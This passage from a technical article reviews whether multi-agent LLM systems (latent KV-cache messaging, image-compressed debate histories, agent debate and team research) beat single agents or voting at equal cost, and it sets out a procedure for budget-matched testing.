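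| Benchmark | Single agent | Text pipeline | LatentMAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 81.1%, 1,280, 449 s | 92.3%, 2,324, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 860, 543 s |
| MedQA | 53.0%, 2,098, 476 s | 75.0%, 4,260, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 1,555, 928 s |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0%, 12,891, 421 s | 53.3%, 38,596, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 8,953, 688 s |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.9%, 6,435, 813 s | 43.4%, 17,986, 5,771 s | 45.5%, 4,571, 854 s |

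The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. Zou and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.8% over the text pipeline. Across their 24 comparisons with that pipeline using Qwen3 models, the gain averages about 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.8% is probably a relative gain. LatentMAS tied in two of the 24 and did slightly worse in four. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the reported improvement amounts to one problem.

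The three intermediate agents finish quickly, and most of the remaining computation goes into the last agent's writing, which is nearly 9,000 tokens per AIME problem. LatentMAS was more accurate and wrote fewer tokens than a single agent in every row above, but took about twice as long on MedQA.

LatentMAS was tested only in pipelines and hierarchies, not in debates. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that methods of this kind run agents one after another, so the result depends on their order. In a debate, several messages arrive at once, so a developer would have to decide how to combine their caches.

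### Compatibility, transfer and readability

Closed models don't expose hidden states or caches, so latent communication is limited to open-weight models. Passing a cache without conversion also requires both agents to run the same model. Two models' caches can have the same dimensions and still encode information differently, for example after one model has had further training.

Token counts leave out the size of latent messages. Li and colleagues treated the size of LatentMAS messages as unknown because their logs listed zero bytes for them, even though each contained a KV cache. The cache grows as each agent in the chain adds to it. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending only selected layers of the cache, and *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) and *LatCom* (2026) compress the messages in other ways.

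Size matters most when agents run on different machines. Liu gives a condition for when sending internal states saves time:

$$\frac{S}{B} + c < T$$

Here $S$ is the size of the message, $B$ the speed of the connection, $T$ the computing time that the transfer avoids, and $c$ the time it takes to set up the transfer, convert the states and insert them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the cache of an 8,000-token trace takes up about 1.05 GB, and its text about 32 kB. At the prefill speed in KVCOMM's tests, processing the text again takes about 1.1 seconds. Sending the cache takes 0.84 seconds over a 10-gigabit network and 8.4 seconds over a 1-gigabit one. If the sender has already written the trace, sending the text is simpler and often faster. Sending the cache saves far more time when the sender can skip writing the trace.

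People can't read latent messages. If a LatentMAS pipeline gives a wrong answer, the developer can't open the critic's message to see whether the critic caught the mistake. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts latent steps into text, but the text is an interpretation. Liu also cites evidence that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with the cache, and suggests sending a short readable message along with the internal states. That restores some oversight, but an agent has to write the extra message.

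### DebateOCR's image of the debate

Wu and colleagues shorten the history in a different way. Their system, DebateOCR, draws the text of all earlier rounds as an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Two existing image encoders, SAM and CLIP, process the picture, and a small adapter turns the result into 256 vision tokens that the model reads in place of the text. The adapter needs training once for each model. These are the results for InternVL 8B on GSM8K, with three agents and five rounds:

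| History | Input tokens | Time per problem | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 59,200 | 145.7 s | 67.5% |
| Text summaries | 18,000 | 154.2 s | 68.5% |
| Image | 4,500 | 64.7 s | 70.5% |

The image cut input tokens by 92% but time by only 56%, because agents still have to write their answers and the token count leaves out the work of encoding the images. SAM divides each image into 4,096 patches, or about 61,000 over the debate's 15 calls, which is slightly more than the number of text tokens in the original debate. SAM has roughly a hundredth as many parameters as the language model, so each patch takes much less computation than a token, but the encoding still takes time.

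The time saved is also suspiciously large. Saving 81 seconds by skipping about 55,000 input tokens implies that the model processed input at under 700 tokens per second, about a tenth of the speed in KVCOMM's tests. The A100 used here is slower than an H100, but not ten times slower. The agents may also have written shorter answers, or the text version may have run inefficiently, so a developer shouldn't expect the same speed-up over a well-tuned text debate.

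Most of the time saving doesn't depend on DebateOCR's special encoder. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MATH, a debate took 144.2 seconds using text, 89.3 seconds using images and the model's own image encoder, and 64.0 seconds using DebateOCR. The two image versions had almost the same accuracy.

One image can't hold an arbitrarily long debate. In the last round on GSM8K, the history had roughly 8,000 tokens, or about 32,000 characters, which left 33 pixels per character. The running example's 96,000 tokens of earlier traces would leave fewer than three pixels per character. Long traces would therefore need several images, which would increase the token count again.

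The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. For the same model, benchmark, resolution and number of rounds, Wu and colleagues report 46.8% in the main results and 76.3% in the image-size test. They argue that agents can recover lost details from one another because each agent's compressed history keeps different information. But in DebateOCR, all agents receive the same image, so a number that is blurred for one agent is blurred for all of them. Replacing the image with a blank one would show how much the agents use the history. People can still read the debate because the program keeps the original text.

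## Testing whether the communication was worth its cost

Even a cheap debate wastes money if the same agents would have done as well without exchanging messages. To check, a developer has to compare the debate with systems that cost as much to run but whose agents don't communicate. The result can depend on how the developer measures cost, because agents in a debate may write no more text than they would in a set of independent attempts, but read far more.

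### Matching the budgets

In the running example, the debate writes as much as 16 independent attempts at the question, but its agents also have messages to read. If agents send everything they write and see only the latest round, the number of independent attempts with the same total tokens is

$$k = NR + (R-1)N^2\,\frac{m}{q+m}$$

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this formula with $N(N-1)$ in place of $N^2$, because agents in that version don't reread their own messages. The table gives the number of independent attempts that match each version of the debate. Prices are for Fable 5.2 without caching.

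| Messages | Equal tokens written | Equal total tokens | Equal price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full traces, latest round | 16 | 61 | 25 |
| Full traces, full transcript | 16 | 106 | 35 |
| Summaries, latest round | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Answers only, latest round | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A test that matches only generated tokens compares the first debate with a vote among 16 attempts, although the money spent on the debate would pay for 25. The test leaves out the 392,000 tokens that the agents read during the debate. When messages are short, matching by generated tokens gives nearly the same number of attempts as matching by money.

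Requiring equal total tokens can be too strict, since it treats a token read as if it cost as much as a token written. Price is a better measure for a provider's customers. If time is scarce, the 410-second debate should be compared with one agent that reasons for 410 seconds (about 32,800 tokens) and with as many parallel attempts as the server can run in that time.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the scarce resource before running the test. Log every call, including calls to judges and calls whose output the program discards. For agents that search the web, add the cost of the searches, as Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, do with a single measure for tokens and tool calls.
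2. Give every system the same model, evidence and tools. If the debaters can run unit tests on their code, the single agent needs them too.
3. Run the debate and the controls in the table below on the same questions.
4. Compare the systems question by question, and calculate a margin of error for the difference. If exactly one of two systems is right on a fifth of the questions, 250 questions give a margin of about 5.5 points either way. A margin of two points takes about 1,900 questions.
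5. Credit the debate with a gain only if it beats a control that spent at least as much. To rule out a gain, it's enough that a control did as well while spending no more.

| Control | What the debate shows if it does better |
| --- | --- |
| Vote among the agents' round-1 answers | The later rounds added something |
| Vote among more independent answers, at equal cost | The money was better spent on debate than on more attempts |
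| Agents revise their own answers without messages | The gain didn't come only from a second try |
| Agents read messages about a different question | The content of the messages helped, and not just the extra text |
| One agent with all the evidence and the whole budget | Dividing the work helped |

The vote among round-1 answers needs no extra model calls, because the debate already produced those answers. Revision without messages costs less than debate, so a fair test gives it more agents. In the running example with full traces, the money spent on the debate would pay for five or six agents that reread only their own last trace, and the debate's total token count would be enough for almost nine.

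*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) plotted the accuracy of coding agents against their cost and found that complex agents did no better than simple baselines, even though some cost orders of magnitude more.

### Equal limits on thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. The teams divided the limit among their members. The questions required several linked facts, which the models had to recall from training. These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

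| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Independent agents and a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Nearly all of debate's lead at 100 tokens comes from two Gemini models, which can exceed the limit. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's visible thinking came to an estimated 177 tokens as a single agent and 559 as a sequential team, although the limit for both was 100. Developers who rely on a provider's budget setting should therefore check how many tokens the model used.

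At higher limits, the single agent often used far fewer tokens than it was allowed. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, Qwen3-30B averaged 1,462 alone and answered 27.1% of the harder set correctly. In a debate, it used 4,465 and scored 24.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000, debate scored 47.0% on the same set, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. Telling the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which removed most of debate's lead.

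The debate in this experiment doesn't test the exchange of reasoning, because each debater is instructed to think privately and output only the final answer. A critic then reads the opposing answer and outputs only an improved one, and a judge picks between the two results. The messages are so short that leaving input tokens out of the budget makes little difference. The experiment also excludes tools.

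Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason for the single agent's advantage. A message is computed from its sender's context, so it can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. A model that used the whole context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as any model given only the messages. Real models can fail to use some of the information in their context, so a team may still do better.

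One experiment tested this by corrupting the model's reasoning before it answered. The sequential team clearly beat the single agent when 70% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added instead. The experiment didn't include long documents, which are the more common problem in practice.

### Revision without messages

*The Cost of Consensus* tests debate against two of the controls above. Ten copies of a model answered each question, revised their answers in two more rounds, and then voted. In the debate, each agent read the answers of its nine peers, with explanations cut to 140 tokens. In the self-correction control, each agent reread only its own answer. In the other control, agents read explanations of unrelated problems. The questions were maths problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult academic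 questions (MMLU-Hard).

| Questions and model | Debate | Unrelated messages | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
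| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row and used less than half as many tokens, though chance could explain the score differences for Llama. On GSM-Hard, a single answer from Qwen scored 25.6%. Debate raised that score by 33 points, but agents that exchanged no messages raised it by 35. Without the controls, the gain from debate could have been credited to communication.

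Reading accounts for almost all of the extra tokens in that row. Qwen wrote 2,428 tokens in the debate and 2,336 in self-correction, but it read 15,812 in the debate and only 3,060 in self-correction. If a test counted only written tokens, these budgets would look nearly equal.

The token counts seem to cover only the last round. Qwen's extra input on GSM-Hard comes to about 142 tokens for each of the 90 messages that ten agents read in one round, close to the 140-token limit. Round 1 uses the same number of tokens with or without debate, so the ratio for the whole run would be somewhat lower than the reported 3.4.

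The experiment used small models and limited maths answers to 350 tokens. Five of the six rows use only 100 questions each. Cutting the explanations to 140 tokens may also have removed useful steps. The experiment is good evidence against this kind of debate among copies of one small model, but it doesn't rule out gains for stronger models that can write longer explanations.

### PACE's comparison at equal total tokens

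Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE counts the tokens agents read as well as those they write. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. Debate scored an estimated 1.5 points lower than voting, with an interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher, so the test can't rule out a small gain from debate. Voting had a clearer advantage in Nguyen and colleagues' test of 980 settings, which also used small models.

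Agents that read messages about other questions scored 55.0%, 1.7 points less than in the real debate. Stopping after round 1 and voting would have saved 78% of the debate's tokens. The estimated loss of 0.8 points could be due to chance. The later rounds mainly produced agreement. The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, while five independent answers were unanimous and wrong on 2.4%.

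PACE also re-examines nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote among several answers. In 53 of these, the system did no better than the vote. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a five-agent debate scored 71.5% on average, which was 4.5 points above a single answer (67.0%) but 3.2 points below a vote among the debaters' first answers (74.7%).

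Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than votes or single agents with a matched budget. That average isn't good evidence of a typical result for the field, because six of the nine studies were designed to audit claims about multi-agent systems and 180 of the 516 configurations came from one paper.

### Why Wunderlich and colleagues found a gain

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same set of questions. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and compared several methods, each with up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer:

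| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer, then a second layer of agents reads all their answers and writes new ones. This repeats until a final call combines the last set. Each layer reads answers only from the layer before it, so inputs don't grow with the number of layers. Voting stopped improving at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest setting tested.

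The disagreement comes partly from how cost is measured. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time on eight graphics cards that process 16 requests at once. Under their formulas, writing a token takes as long as reading about 12.5. By that measure, the running example's debate with full traces is equivalent to 20 independent attempts, compared with 25 by price and 61 by total tokens. The formulas also leave out the time to read the KV cache, which grows with longer inputs. These choices favour methods that read a lot, though running time is more relevant than a token count to someone who rents the hardware.

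The other reason is that the leads are uncertain. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so chance could easily explain debate's 1.3-point lead over self-consistency. Mixture-of-agents has a more convincing lead of 2.7 points, but the table shows the best of many settings, chosen on the same questions used for the reported scores, which tends to exaggerate the winner's score. PACE classes the result as undetermined because the study compares methods at roughly similar costs and doesn't match them question by question.

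Model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In PACE's test, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote using the same number of tokens, while Wunderlich and colleagues found it among the most efficient methods. The two studies used different settings and different measures of cost, so mixture-of-agents seems worth including in a developer's own test.

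The same experiments suggest trying a larger model first. No method got the 8B model above 53%, while a single answer from the 70B model scored 64.3% and needed less computation than the largest 8B settings. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the available computation is no more than about three times that of a single answer.

Other favourable results are harder to attribute to messages. In *ProST* (2025), a team of three 14-billion-parameter models outperformed a single 32-billion-parameter model and used less computation (1.06 teraFLOPs compared with 1.36). But only the team had extra training for the task. PaCoRe's lead over voting has the same weakness.

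### Split evidence and long inputs

When agents start with different facts, a vote among them may fail no matter how many answers it includes. PACE tested this on the hidden-profile task described earlier, in which the shared evidence is misleading. A vote among 30 answers, each based on one agent's partial evidence, scored 1.0%, while the debate scored 18.2% with nearly the same number of tokens.

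The debate clearly won the equal-budget test, but it still did worse than guessing. Agents that read messages about other problems scored 24.8% with about 50% more tokens. When an agent's peers all shared its wrong answer, it dropped that answer 63% of the time after reading the unrelated messages, compared with 4% in the real debate, so the real messages mostly reinforced the mistake. Messages can help much more when they supply missing facts, as they did with the inhibitory router.

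Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, prove what agents can gain by dividing a long input. They model each agent as a simplified transformer that holds an equal share of the input and can write reasoning or send short messages. With $L$ items of input and $N$ agents, the results for three kinds of task are:

| Task | Longest chain of steps | Messages | Benefit of more agents |
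| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall: find the value stored under a given key | Constant | Constant | Each agent holds less text |
| State tracking: apply $L$ changes in order | About $L/N + \log N$ | Proportional to $N$ | Each agent holds less text, and the work takes less time |
| Multi-step lookup: follow $k$ linked facts | Proportional to $k$ | Proportional to $k$ | Each agent holds less text, but the work may take no less time |

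One simple state-tracking task is deciding whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. A single agent needs a chain of reasoning whose length is proportional to the string's. Thirty-two agents can each process 32 bits, then combine their results in pairs over five rounds. Ignoring constant factors, that takes about 37 steps instead of 1,024.

Multi-step lookup doesn't speed up in the same way. If the task is to find the boss of George's friend, and one agent has the friend's name while another has the name of that friend's boss, the second search can't begin until the first has identified the friend.

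The paper also proves that one agent can imitate any team using the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor. Dividing the work can therefore save time or allow a larger input, but it can't reduce total work by more than a constant factor. The count includes tokens that agents write or receive but not the initial reading, so it doesn't directly give the cost in money.

Voting can't replace these messages if each voter may write too few steps. In the odd-or-even task, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with a power of $L$ if each voter sees the whole string but may write only about $\log L$ steps. One agent that may write enough steps can still solve the task alone.

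Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the designs with Llama 3.3 70B. In documents of up to 100,000 words, agents that each read one part found a hidden fact almost every time, while a vote among agents that read the whole document failed completely when the fact was in some positions. Messages also helped with multi-step lookup as the number of steps grew, although voting sometimes did better with four steps. The researchers wrote the communication plans in advance, so the agents didn't have to work out whom to ask.

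### Anthropic's research system

Searching for many separate facts suits a team because the searches don't depend on one another. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which Claude Opus 4 led several Claude Sonnet 4 workers. In results that the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the company's post, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

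Anthropic also reported that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If those averages apply to the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The Decoder reports that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's internal testing. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more searching.

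An equal-budget test would let the single agent use the extra tokens too, for example by running about four independent searches and combining their reports in a final call. If the single agent did as well, the team's way of using the tokens would be better only if the team finished sooner. Anthropic's result does show that a team can use a large token budget productively on broad searches, which matters when the answer is valuable and one agent would stop too early. The models are well over a year old, so the size of the gain may be different now.

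### Results from late 2026

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) searched for better instructions for a single agent and for a three-role team, with the same total number of model calls for each. The search raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points and the team's by 11.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even when the team had two to three times as much computation, both scored 73.9%. Equal numbers of calls don't guarantee equal numbers of tokens, but the second result makes it unlikely that the team did no better because it had too little computation.

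*Multi-agent System for Automatic Discovery of Pareto-optimal Meta-solvers for PDEs* (2026) reports better results for a team of agents than for a single agent. The agents designed programs to solve equations from physics and received feedback from running them. The team and the single agent could each propose 240 candidates, with the same number of attempts to repair them. The team produced 193 programs that ran to completion, and the single agent produced 59. On two of the four problems, only the team produced any working solvers.

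The study didn't give the team and the single agent equal token budgets, so the single agent might have caught up if it had spent as many tokens on further attempts. But in this work, the time spent running candidates can matter more than the price of the model. On a three-dimensional problem, the team needed 25 minutes of computing per completed candidate, while the single agent needed 90. A critic that catches bad designs before they run could save enough computing time to justify many extra tokens.

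On routine work, the extra model calls may not improve the results. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) compared a team of agents, a single agent and an ordinary program with fixed rules on 42 assignments. In the revised test, all three followed the requirements equally well. The model calls cost $5.63 for the team and $2.13 for the single agent, and the program needed none.
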